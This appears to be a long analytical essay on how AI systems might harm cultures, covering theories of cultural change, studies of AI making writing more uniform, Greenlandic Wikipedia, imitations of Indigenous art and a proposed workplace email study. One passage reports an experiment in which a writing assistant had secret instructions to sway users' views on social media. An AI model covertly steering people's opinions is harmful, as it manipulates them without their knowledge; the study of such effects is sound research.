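In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, Jeremy Waldron objected that cultures have always mixed and that real communities "do not come ready-packaged". The Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales all influenced American culture without belonging to a single cultural structure. Waldron concluded that people need cultural materials, which can come from anywhere, and that protecting a supposedly pure version of a culture could cripple its ability to adapt. If a chatbot introduced Dakar's drummers to Brazilian samba and they borrowed from it, Waldron would presumably see no harm to repair.

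Kymlicka replied that borrowed options become meaningful only once they are part of a society's shared practices and language. On this view, protecting a culture lets its members continue their practices for as long as they wish, without preventing change. In *Rethinking Culture*, Patten (2011) draws from Kymlicka's work a possible distinction between a culture changing because its members choose to give something up and a culture disappearing because outsiders impose the conditions that end it.

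Quebec fits this line well. During the Quiet Revolution, mainly in the 1960s, French-speaking Quebecers transformed their society, and many stopped going to church. Devout people may have grieved, but Quebecers themselves made the change and a recognisable Quebec culture continued.

The distinction does not work for Misael, whose story Patten takes from John Terborgh. Misael was a Machiguenga man from the Peruvian Amazon, famous for his skill with a bow and arrow. The missionary school in his village was poor, so he moved his family to the river port of Boca Manu, which had a better one. His archery was of little use there, so he took menial work, and his children were soon growing up among Spanish speakers. Nobody forced him to leave, but if enough families did the same, Machiguenga culture would end within a generation or two.

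Patten therefore replaces choice with control over *transmission*, which is how people pass a culture on. A culture continues while its existing members control most of what shapes the next generation, such as family life, schools, work and the media. French-speaking Quebecers still raised and taught the next generation during the Quiet Revolution, whereas Misael's children would have teachers, and later bosses, who were not Machiguenga.

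This separates change from loss better than Kymlicka's line does, but a loss may not be a harm. Misael thought his children would live better in Boca Manu, and he may have been right. But it seems wrong that he could get them a decent school only by leaving the place where his skill mattered. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) describes many Indigenous peoples giving up their languages to escape discrimination or make a living, and adds that pressures within a community often originate outside it.

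A workable test is whether members would have kept the practice if they could have had the schooling, income or respect without giving it up. Most Quebecers who stopped attending Mass would presumably say no, while Misael might well say yes about his archery. People can't always know what they would have done, but a researcher could compare families like his with Machiguenga families whose villages have good schools.

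### What an output does and what follows from it

Researchers often use "harm" both for what a system does and for what happens to people as a result. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, using a theory that the philosopher J. L. Austin developed for human speech. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the theory distinguishes the words (the *locution*), their purpose as a request (the *illocution*) and their effects in the world (the *perlocution*), which may differ from what was requested, as when someone passes the pepper instead.

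Corvi and colleagues match a system's behaviour to the illocution and a harm to the perlocution. Because a chatbot has no intentions, they locate the purpose of its sentences in *uptake*, or how a human reader understands them. They also distinguish effects that occur when the system produces the output from those that come later.

One earlier taxonomy blurred this distinction by listing reduced participation in public life alongside stereotyping and erasure. Corvi and colleagues point out that reduced participation is an effect, so researchers can't measure it from a system's outputs alone. They suggest studying people's behaviour over time under different experimental conditions.

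They define representational harm as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, and hold that this happens as soon as a system reproduces a picture of the world that involves the hierarchy. A demeaning sentence would then do harm even if nobody ever read it. This definition assumes that outputs strengthen the hierarchy, a claim that needs evidence.

The scheme from Corvi and colleagues also deals with particular utterances, such as "There's no such thing as" followed by the name of a group. A travel adviser could leave out a whole region without ever writing such a sentence, and Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover patterns across many outputs. The definition from Liu and colleagues handles omissions better because it compares an output with a preferable alternative, but it doesn't establish how large any effect on people is.

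Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm mention only behaviour, such as discrimination or violence, which is at best a sign of the harm. They would count changes in thought, feeling or emotion that may leave someone worse off. For example, an applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk may still get the loan but think less of himself.

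In Chien and Danks's main example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and it names only men, including Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar. They suggest that women and girls who read this might be less inclined to pursue the sport. The conversation was real, but they didn't measure its effect on any reader, so the harms they list are hypotheses.

They match several such harms with existing psychological questionnaires. One harm, a "reduction in options considered", is very close to the harm Kymlicka thinks culture protects people from. But one of the measures they suggest for it, the Decision Regret Scale, would often miss it, because people don't regret not choosing an option that never occurred to them. It would be better to ask people which options they are considering, before and after they use the system.

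Chien and Danks acknowledge that these harms are hard to measure. Questionnaires after every conversation would annoy users and distort the results. Some harms might take years or decades to appear, and by then it would be hard to trace them to a particular chatbot. An effect too small to matter to any one person may also matter a great deal across a group.

### From a travel answer to a drummer in Dakar

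For a fault to harm a cultural system through people's choices, several things have to happen in turn:

*output → exposure → uptake → change in practice → lost income or transmission → a loss that members judge harmful*

Some harms are more direct. A blasphemous answer may hurt a believer as soon as they read it, whether or not it harms the religion. But the claim that biased travel advice damages West African cultures depends on every step in the causal chain from the advice to the damage.

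Qadri and colleagues found no city in Western Africa among PaLM 2's 280 travel recommendations, though their choice of requests may partly explain the gap. Showing that current AI travel advice also omits the region would require repeating the test on current products, with questions that real travellers ask.

**Exposure.** For a fault to cause harm, people must then see the answers. Qadri and colleagues cite estimates that online travel is a $475 billion industry and that about two thirds of travel revenue in 2022 came from online sales. These figures suggest a large potential audience, but most people who book online may not have asked a language model where to go. Measuring exposure would require usage records, which companies rarely publish. The records would also need to separate open questions from specific ones, since someone who asks where to stay in Accra already has the city in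 mind.

People who see a chatbot's answer may ignore it. To test whether the answer affects their choices, researchers could randomly give some travellers the chatbot's usual recommendations and others a version that sometimes includes Dakar or Accra, then ask a month later which places they had considered. Random assignment matters because people who rely on chatbots may differ from other travellers in age, budget or taste for adventure. A third group should use a search engine or guidebook, which might also leave out Dakar, so that researchers can estimate the chatbot's own effect.

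Measuring actual trips is much harder. Suppose a fairer chatbot named one city per answer, chose a West African city once in fifty answers, and persuaded one user in five to go where it suggested. It would raise a user's chance of visiting the region by 0.4 percentage points (0.02 × 0.20). If 1% of users would have gone anyway, an experiment would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A change in the places people consider would probably be larger and easier to detect, which is a practical reason to measure thoughts as well as behaviour.

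**Change in practice.** A tiny effect per person could still matter to the region. If one international traveller in ten asked such a chatbot where to go and one in five followed its advice, West Africa would lose about 0.04% of the world's international trips (0.10 × 0.02 × 0.20) because of the omission, or 560,000 of about 1.4 billion a year. If one in twenty asked and one in ten followed the advice, it would lose 140,000. All these rates are invented, and the two estimates differ fourfold, so one can infer little without measuring the rates.

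Actual arrivals would be a check on such estimates. If a travel assistant launched in some countries before others, researchers could compare visitors from the two sets:

*estimated effect = change in arrivals from countries with the assistant − change in arrivals from countries without it*

If arrivals rose by 3% from the first set and 8% from the second, the estimated effect would be −5 percentage points, even though tourism grew overall. But air fares, visa rules, exchange rates, epidemics and news of fighting in the region could produce the same pattern. The comparison works only if arrivals from the two sets would otherwise have changed at a similar rate, which they may not have, because companies tend to launch products in rich countries first.

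Fewer tourists would harm drumming only if tourists help sustain it. A researcher would need to know how much drummers earn from hotels, whether weddings could replace that income, and whether fewer children were learning to play. Young people might stop learning for other reasons, such as longer schooling or better wages elsewhere. Tourism can also damage a practice, for example if hotels want twenty-minute shows of the three best-known rhythms. A fall in visitors could then lower drummers' incomes but widen the range of rhythms they play.

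**Judgement.** Finally, the people concerned have to regard the result as a harm. Researchers should ask them about changes in drumming before mentioning AI, to avoid suggesting the answer. They should include former drummers and the children who never learned, because those still playing have fared best. A drummer's daughter who became a nurse may be glad she did and still wish that someone had taught her brother to drum.

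Qadri and colleagues' evidence covers only the output of one model. The remaining steps from that output to cultural harm are plausible, but the evidence does not include an estimate of how many visits, jobs or rhythms West Africa has lost. Researchers could also start with a possible harm and look for its causes. If drumming families reported fewer pupils, for example, they could check whether AI was one of the reasons. This would be slower than testing a model, but researchers would be less likely to spend years tracing the effects of a fault that had hurt nobody.

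### Signs of the five harms

The five harms that Prabhakaran and colleagues named in 2022 would appear in different places. The examples below are illustrative, and each sign of harm could also have a cause unrelated to AI.

| Harm | Where people might feel it | Sign to look for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural barriers | A clinic whose voice assistant can't follow the local dialect | Patients switch to the national language or stop calling | Staff already preferred the national language |
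| Imposing hegemonic classifications | An archive that uses software to sort family records | Local kinship terms disappear from new entries | Officials shortened the forms |
| Safety gaps | Roads used by cars whose software learned from Western streets | More collisions with people crossing in the usual local way | Heavier traffic |
| Violating cultural values | Religious classes that use AI-written material | Parents complain or withdraw their children | An older dispute about who runs the classes |
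| Cultural erasure | Schools, craft markets and tourist sites | Children can retell fewer local stories; fewer people learn a craft | Families moved to the city |

A company could detect the clinic's problem within weeks by comparing calls before and after it installed the assistant. Erasure might take a generation to become visible, so a short trial that found no effect would be poor evidence of safety. Complaints are an unreliable guide to either, because a patient who gives up on the assistant may hang up without complaining.

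### Instruments that assess a culture's condition

To tell whether a culture changed after an AI system arrived, researchers need a record of its condition beforehand. For languages, linguists already have a method in UNESCO's 2003 guide, which sets out nine factors. Six concern vitality: transmission between generations, the number of speakers, the share of the group who speak it, the settings in which they use the language, its use in new media, and the availability of teaching materials. Two more cover the attitudes of governments and of the speakers themselves, and the last covers how well the language is documented.

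According to Dwyer (2011), speakers or outsiders can apply the factors, most of which are graded from 0 to 5, but only if someone has already done a small local survey of language use. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* reports that scholars generally consider transmission the key factor. The table gives UNESCO's scale for transmission, with an invented equivalent for drumming.

| Grade | Who uses the language | A possible equivalent for drumming |
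|---|---|---|
| 5, safe | All ages, from children up | Children in most drumming families learn to play |
| 4, unsafe | Some children in all settings, or all children in a few | Some children learn, or children learn only for hotel shows |
| 3, definitively endangered | Mostly the parents' generation and older | The youngest players are mostly parents |
| 2, severely endangered | Mostly the grandparents' generation and older | The youngest players are mostly grandparents |
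| 1, critically endangered | Very few people, mostly great-grandparents | A few very old players remain |
| 0, extinct | Nobody | Nobody plays |

The scale would work badly for some practices. People often take up a craft or a religious office in middle age, so a healthy tradition with no young members could look endangered.

UNESCO warns against using any factor alone. Every child in a community may speak its language, but if the language has only a few hundred speakers, a single disaster could scatter them. UNESCO also cautions that even a grade of 5 doesn't guarantee a language will survive, because speakers may stop passing it on at any time.

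The factors are useful for the later links in the chain because they describe people's lives rather than a model's outputs. But they change slowly and don't identify causes. If children started asking a chatbot for homework help in French instead of Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, the transmission grade might stay the same for years. The new media grade could change sooner, and a yearly survey of which language children use on each device would be more sensitive still.

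In a *cultural impact assessment*, assessors work with local people to try to predict how a proposed dam, mine or road would affect their sacred sites, customs and livelihoods. In New Zealand, Māori tribes often write these assessments themselves. The Akwé: Kon guidelines, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2004, recommend such assessments for developments that may affect Indigenous peoples' lands and sacred sites.

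The method fits a particular deployment much better than a general chatbot, which has no site and may affect too many peoples to consult them all. Suppose a ministry wanted to put an AI tutor into schools in Machiguenga villages. Assessors could record who teaches the children and in which language, grade the language's vitality, and agree with parents on which changes would end the project. If the ministry chose half the villages at random to start a year early, the others would provide a fair comparison.

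Patten's account suggests asking whether Machiguenga teachers could change the tutor's lessons or switch it off, which a test of its answers would not show. A tutor that taught well but only in Spanish might put parents in much the same position as Misael, without their leaving the village.

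## Evidence from writing, small languages and creative work

Researchers have got furthest in tracing how AI output leads to cultural harm in writing, because they can randomly assign people an AI assistant and see what changes. For small languages, Indigenous art and creators' income, most of the evidence comes from volunteers, journalists, artists and industry forecasts.

### Indian and American writers

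*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 participants chosen at random saw suggestions from GPT-4o in grey, which they could accept with the tab key. GPT-4o's instructions didn't name a country, but its first suggestion to Indians was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

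To measure similarity, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding and compared the embeddings in pairs:

*similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)*

A and B are the two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and A · B means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike with AI.

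This score can't show which group moved towards the other. The researchers therefore compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and then Americans who had AI with Indians who did not. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.12 in the second. Indians moved further, but both effects are small.

The emails changed more. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 83% of the time for emails written without AI, but only 60% of the time for emails written with it. Always guessing India would have been right 55% of the time, since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian, so those emails contained almost nothing the program could use to identify the writer's country.

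The published significance tests make these findings look more certain than they are. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people took part and each essay appears in dozens of pairs. Later experiments make it likely that the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

The essays themselves show more clearly what went missing. Without AI, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, another called the festival "a time filled with happiness and warmth", a description that would fit Christmas equally well. The choice of subject changed less. Three of 24 Indians wrote about Christmas without AI and five of 36 with it, nearly the same rate. A smaller share chose an Indian public figure when they had AI (44% against 54%), but chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small.

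The Identity Erasure Rate measures what a model removes from a text. This experiment also tests how much of a model's text writers accept, because they could reject every suggestion. Indians took 53% of their final text from GPT-4o and Americans took 42%, so much of the similarity between the two groups' writing must come from GPT-4o's own prose. The participants earned $2 and finished faster with AI, which gave them little reason to work on a better sentence about Diwali. Each took part once, and nobody wrote again later without the suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show whether anyone's own way of writing changed.

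### Apologising to the boss

The influence does not always run towards American habits. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own languages. They wrote the first alone. For the other two they could start from an AI draft, once in a direct style and once in an indirect style full of apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words, and compared each person's score with the first email:

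| Writers | Change with an indirect draft | Change with a direct draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | +0.2 | −3.7 |
| American | +4.9 | −0.5 |

Americans wrote very apologetically when the draft was very apologetic. Sakai and colleagues conclude that any mismatch between the draft's style and the writer's culture can shift the writing, whichever country the style comes from.

The experiment's design made a large shift likely. On average, 87 to 95% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so the emails were almost certain to share its style, and the change was bound to be largest where the draft differed most from what the person would have written. The researchers had also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast, and they excluded anyone who didn't ask for a draft both times, which removed 50 of 139 Americans but only three of 89 Japanese. The experiment is good evidence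 that people will send their boss an email in a style they would not have chosen, but it doesn't estimate the effect of Gmail or Outlook on Japanese offices.

It also found, reassuringly, that Japanese employees writing without AI were still far more indirect than Americans several years after chatbots became common. But nobody had measured the gap the same way before 2022, so it may have narrowed since then.

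Using an LLM may change the content of people's writing as well as the style. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had it write much of the text produced nearly 70% more neutral essays, and more of them felt that the result was not in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may be more willing to let it write the essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would be fairer.

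A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem. They had AI models edit 86 student essays from 2021. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A Claude Haiku model, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. Anyone who accepted that edit without reading it would have submitted an argument that made no sense.

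### After the assistant has gone

AI changes a creative practice only if its effect lasts after people stop using it. In Liu, Zhou and colleagues' *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a pen or a brick. About half used ChatGPT on days two to six, and nobody used it on the first or last day. On day 30, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users' ideas had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. The two groups' averages had been almost equal on the first day.

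This goes a step further than the experiment with Indian and American writers, because people were still producing more similar ideas 24 days after they last used the tool. But the study is small and ends with a single question about a sponge, and its comparison of pairs raises the same statistical difficulty. It also doesn't show whether people would keep describing Diwali in borrowed phrases, since they know far more about their own festivals than about sponges.

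Effects on people's opinions may last too. Liu Xia (2026), in *AI与人*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports an experiment in which a writing assistant had secret instructions to favour or oppose social media. The assistant influenced what people wrote, and it still affected the views they gave in a survey weeks later.

### Convergence outside the laboratory

Many people now choose to write with AI, so researchers have looked for its effects in ordinary texts. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 880,000 texts. When language models polished people's writing, the variance in its complexity fell by 21 to 50%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, fell by about 11 to 29%. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), the study also found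 that variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared and declined further as use grew.

Johnson, Duckworth and Green compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that the words had become more varied but the ideas less varied. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes a review of 19 studies that found AI had a small but statistically significant homogenising effect. Lee also reports a study of news articles in 34 languages, which found that words AI tends to overuse had become more common in 26 of them. Journalists may have used chatbots or picked up the words from reading.

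*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) comes closer to measuring culture by looking for traces of scientists' native languages in the English of their research abstracts. The traces were weaker after language models spread, and weaker still when a model rewrote every abstract. The rewriting test gives an upper limit on the effect, because many scientists don't use AI for writing or use it only for a few sentences. It is also hard to call the loss a harm without asking the scientists. A Korean chemist may be glad that reviewers can no longer guess where she comes from, while a Nigerian novelist would probably mind losing the same kind of trace.

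#### When shorter comments look like fresher ideas

Comparisons over time need more care than experiments, as Liu and Shu (2026) found in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* when they rechecked Liu's earlier study. That study had used the average similarity between embeddings from the DeBERTa model to conclude that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release.

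Liu and Shu cut long comments to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first ten words and 0.968 when they kept 150, although the authors and topics were identical. That difference is eight times the change the original study had attributed to the period after ChatGPT. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022, when their length stopped falling, so a measure that mostly tracked length made it look as if their ideas had been diversifying until then.

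Liu and Shu also replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, from any period and either political side. This should have removed the difference between conservatives and liberals if it came from their ideas, but the scrambled data still reproduced 81% of it. Once Liu and Shu properly accounted for length, the difference disappeared.

The experiment with Indian and American writers is much less likely to have this flaw. Its essays were of similar length, and it used an OpenAI embedding model. Liu and Shu rated no study of this design as at risk when it used that type of model. A well-known experiment on AI-assisted short stories also held up under their checks. Sourati and colleagues measured complexity instead of embedding similarity, so the flaw does not apply to their result, though changes other than AI since 2022 could also have affected it.

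Writers can also resist, and Liu Xia reports that many people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. The same article quotes the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who points out that new small cultures have kept appearing under globalisation even as the number of languages has fallen. If Acerbi is right, a drop in variety shortly after a new technology arrives does not reliably predict what will happen over the next 50 years.

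### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. The MIT Technology Review article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything on it. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all the articles, and over time more of them seemed to be copied from machine translations.

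The committee that oversees Wikipedia's language editions has since agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later AI tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. But the committee also found that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades.

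Most of Greenlandic Wikipedia's problems are therefore older than today's chatbots. Wehr made his deletions before ChatGPT existed, and the site has been short of Greenlandic writers since its early years. People used AI tools to write articles that Greenlandic speakers had not written. The site's closure is also weak evidence of the health of the language, which children in Greenland still learn at home and at school.

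The "doom spiral" in the article's title is a loop in which bad machine translations enter Wikipedia, companies train new models on those pages because they have little other text in the language, and people use the new models to write more bad pages. The Greenlandic case documents the bad pages well but doesn't show how much they damaged any later model. Developers could find out fairly cheaply by training two copies of a translation model, one with the suspect pages and one without, and asking Greenlandic speakers to judge the translations without knowing which copy made them.

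MIT Technology Review also found AI-generated books for learners of small languages on sale at Amazon. A linguist thought one phrasebook for Inuktitut, a Canadian relative of Greenlandic, was nonsense. A beginner can't tell, and someone trying to recover a grandparent's language may have no speaker nearby to ask. The danger to learners is real, but the evidence shows only that bad books are available to them. Nobody appears to have tested people who used one, or counted how many gave up learning the language. A simple study could give some beginners a checked phrasebook and others an AI-written one, then have speakers assess what they learned and correct their mistakes.

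Larger Wikipedia communities can defend themselves better against faulty AI translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how paid contributors used AI to translate articles and introduced unsourced sentences and material from unrelated sources. Editors noticed, changed the rules and restricted some contributors. This requires volunteers who can read the language and have time to spare, and the Greenlandic edition never had them.

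### AI in language revival

Some communities use the same technology to strengthen their languages. Te Hiku Media's speech recognition, which it offers only under its own data terms, makes decades of Māori radio searchable. A learner can find a recording of an elder using a word in conversation, and a teacher can collect examples of a local dialect without listening to hundreds of hours of tape. Transcription mistakes matter less here than mistakes in a phrasebook, because users can check the original recording.

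These benefits deserve the same scrutiny as the harms. An accuracy of 92% describes the software's output, just as a count of bad Wikipedia pages does. Showing that the software helps the language would require evidence that people use the archive, that learners who use it speak better, and eventually that more children grow up with Māori. The last would be especially hard to attribute to AI, because in 1982 Māori families opened preschools run entirely in the language, and the revival has grown stronger since.

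Much of the difference seems to come from whether a language's own community controls the work. Te Hiku began with recordings its community valued and people who could spot mistakes, while outsiders filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with text they couldn't read. A Greenlandic group with its own editors might make very good use of machine translation for first drafts.

### Imitations of Indigenous art

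Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada, works as a fashion model and makes formline designs, a Pacific Northwest coast style that depicts animals and other figures with flowing lines. She describes competing with computer-generated models for jobs and expects AI to affect all her career plans (O'Malley, 2026, *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*). She calls AI's creative uses "horrifying" but is glad of its help with data in her neuroscience degree.

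Her account is first-hand evidence that one line of work is exposed to this competition. She doesn't give the number of jobs she has lost, and her fears about the rest of her career are predictions, though they may well prove right. An image generator takes seconds to produce something that resembles formline, and most buyers of a printed cushion couldn't tell that the shapes break the rules of the style.

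Existing figures on fake art are easy to misread as evidence about AI. In *Is Canada's art scene ready for AI?*, Karamali (2026) reports that a Toronto art fraud firm had removed more than 50 forgeries of works by the Anishinaabe painter Norval Morrisseau from the market in 2026. The figure doesn't separate AI fakes from paintings by human forgers, who have been faking Morrisseau's work since the 1990s. Australia had a similar problem before image generators were widely available. Its Productivity Commission estimated in 2022 that more than half of spending on Indigenous-style souvenirs went on inauthentic goods.

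AI could worsen the trade in fake Indigenous art by letting people without any skill make forgeries. To measure this effect, researchers could track a fixed sample of online shops, have Indigenous artists identify imitations, and look for signs that AI made them. They could also use sales records from community art centres to check whether income fell more for prints and souvenirs, which AI can imitate cheaply, than for original paintings with proof of who made them. An equal fall would suggest a general slump in the art market.

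AI may harm a community even if no artist loses a sale. If software combines sacred designs from several clans into wallpaper, those clans lose some control over how others use their images. The law may offer them little help. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* explains that Australian law protects some aspects of Indigenous cultural property but doesn't recognise it as a right. A parliamentary committee on AI and copyright was due to report on 30 November 2026.

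### Forecasts of creators' income

In February 2026, UNESCO published a report on cultural policy in more than 120 countries. According to UN News (2026), it forecasts that by 2028 AI-generated content could reduce the revenues of music creators by 24% and those of people who work in film and other audiovisual media by 21%. The OECD's *UNESCO Warns of AI-Driven Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, makes the same point.

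The percentages are also identical to those in a 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators. *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, a summary by the German society GEMA, puts the total at €22 billion over five years. UNESCO appears to be repeating the earlier forecast, so the two publications shouldn't count as separate evidence. The royalty societies also have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to pay their members, which is a reason to check the forecast's assumptions.

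GEMA refers to revenue "at risk", which may mean a shortfall from what creators would otherwise have earned in 2028. That is different from a fall below today's level:

*revenue in 2028 = revenue today × (1 + growth without AI) × (1 − share lost to AI)*

If music revenue would have grown by 30% without AI and creators lost 24% of that larger total, they would earn 1.30 × 0.76 = 0.99 times what they earn now. Their income would look flat, and measuring the loss would require an estimate of how much it would have grown without AI. If revenue would not have grown anyway, their income would fall by 24%.

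Researchers could use royalty statements to replace part of the forecast with data on actual earnings. AI can easily supply background music for advertisements but can't replace a band at a wedding, so they could compare earnings from these two kinds of work before and after good music generators appeared. They would need separate results for musicians in small languages, because a world total could hide heavy losses among them. A Wolof singer might be safer than an English one while AI sings badly in Wolof, but might lose that protection as the models improve.

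*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about how creators work. In its experiment, AI helped professional illustrators make quick progress at first but reduced what they gained from further effort. Many chose to stop earlier and accept a worse picture. Their practice changed, at least during the experiment. If this change spread, apprentices might see fewer examples of what long effort can achieve, but the study did not follow anyone's career or look at a particular artistic tradition.

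### A study that could settle one case

Workplace email in Japan would make a good test. Researchers can already measure the style of emails, an AI assistant can write them in a direct or indirect style, and new employees learn how to address a superior partly from the emails they see. A two-year study would be long enough to include two groups of graduates, since most start work in April.

Sixty offices with about 20 people each could take part. For three months nobody would have an assistant, and everyone would write several test emails to establish a baseline. The researchers would then divide the offices at random:

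- Twenty would get an assistant that drafts in a direct style.
- Twenty would get an equally fast assistant that follows the style of the office's own earlier emails.
- Twenty would have no assistant until the end.

Randomising whole offices matters because colleagues copy one another. It also increases the number of people required:

*people per group = (15.7 ÷ d²) × [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, *m* is the number of people in each office, and *r* is the share of the variation that lies between offices. With *d* = 0.3, *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.05, each group needs 340 people, or 17 offices, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using 20 offices allows for people who change jobs.

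Every three months, the staff would write test emails with the assistant switched off. The two email and essay experiments lacked this step, so we can't tell whether people's own writing habits had changed or they were just using the assistant's wording. The new graduates' emails would show whether the older style was still passing to the next generation. The researchers should report the length of the emails as well as their style, and ask people in the third group whether they were using chatbots privately.

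Before mentioning AI, interviewers would ask graduates, managers and clients what had changed in the way people wrote to each other, and whether they minded. They should keep each group's answers separate, since a graduate may be relieved to stop apologising while a manager feels slighted. At the end, everyone would try both assistants and choose one to keep. Since both save the same amount of time, the choice would show whether people wanted the older style when it took no longer to use. This is close to the test for telling a harmful loss from a change people welcome.

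The staff, the managers and the researchers should agree on how to read the results before the study starts:

| Result | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Emails become more direct only while people use the direct assistant | AI changes the texts but not people's own habits |
| Emails stay more direct with the assistant off, and most people choose the assistant that keeps the older style | AI has caused a loss that members would have avoided |
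| Emails stay more direct, and most people choose the direct assistant | AI has caused a change that most members accept; any group that objects needs separate attention |
| Emails become equally direct in all three groups | Something other than the assistants is changing the style |
| The results rule out a lasting difference of 0.3 standard deviations | Any effect on habits within two years is small |
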